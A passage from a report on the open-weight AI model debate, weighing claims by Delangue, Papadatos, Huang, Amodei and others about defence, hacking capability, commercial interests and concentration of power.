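| Local and private use | Surveys of how many developers use open models | How much sensitive data stays private as a result |
| Neglected languages | Individual projects | Accuracy and benefit to speakers |
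| Defence | Flaws found, and one well-documented investigation | Attacks prevented |

### Delangue and Papadatos on defence

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the tools that stopped the attack on his company could stop millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He told TechCrunch that attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

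They are partly talking about different defenders. Hugging Face had the staff and machines to use GLM-5.2, while a hospital may have old equipment that it can't switch off to install a patch. The slow repairs after Heartbleed support Papadatos's view in the case of small operators.

Papadatos concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Withholding them protects the hospital only if every developer does it, and a small security firm trying to help may have one less tool. Researchers could test the two men's claims by giving an open model to several kinds of organisation and measuring how long each takes to fix the problems it finds.

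Hugging Face gains when more people publish and download models, so Delangue has a commercial reason to stress the benefits. SaferAI is a non-profit with no model to sell, but it works on AI risk, and alarming results bring it attention.

### Huang and Amodei on release

The best-known dispute is between Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Huang wants the United States to develop more open models, while Amodei favours more caution, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

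Nvidia and Anthropic both have a lot of money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. They say that if open models remain nearly as good at a fraction of the price, it would be disastrous for the profit margins of the leading closed-model companies.

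OpenAI has interests on both sides, since it sells closed models and has published the open model gpt-oss. Within days of GLM-5.3's release, its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with advanced hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. American companies that build open models also have a stake. Hedlin writes that some struggle to raise money because they give their weights away, and proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet standards for performance and safety.

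Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data on harm. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall he questioned leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies, and Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models. No benchmark measures that benefit, and people who agree about every test of GLM-5.3 could still disagree about how much the benefit is worth.

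The commercial stakes give little reason to doubt that GLM-5.3 is a capable hacking tool. Government testers in the United States and Japan reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, and Z.ai delayed the model's release because of its hacking ability. The US government may want to publicise the faults of Chinese models because it competes with China, but that hardly explains why Z.ai would say the same about its own product. The commercial stakes matter more when Huang or Amodei argues about who should be allowed to have a model than when either describes what it can do.
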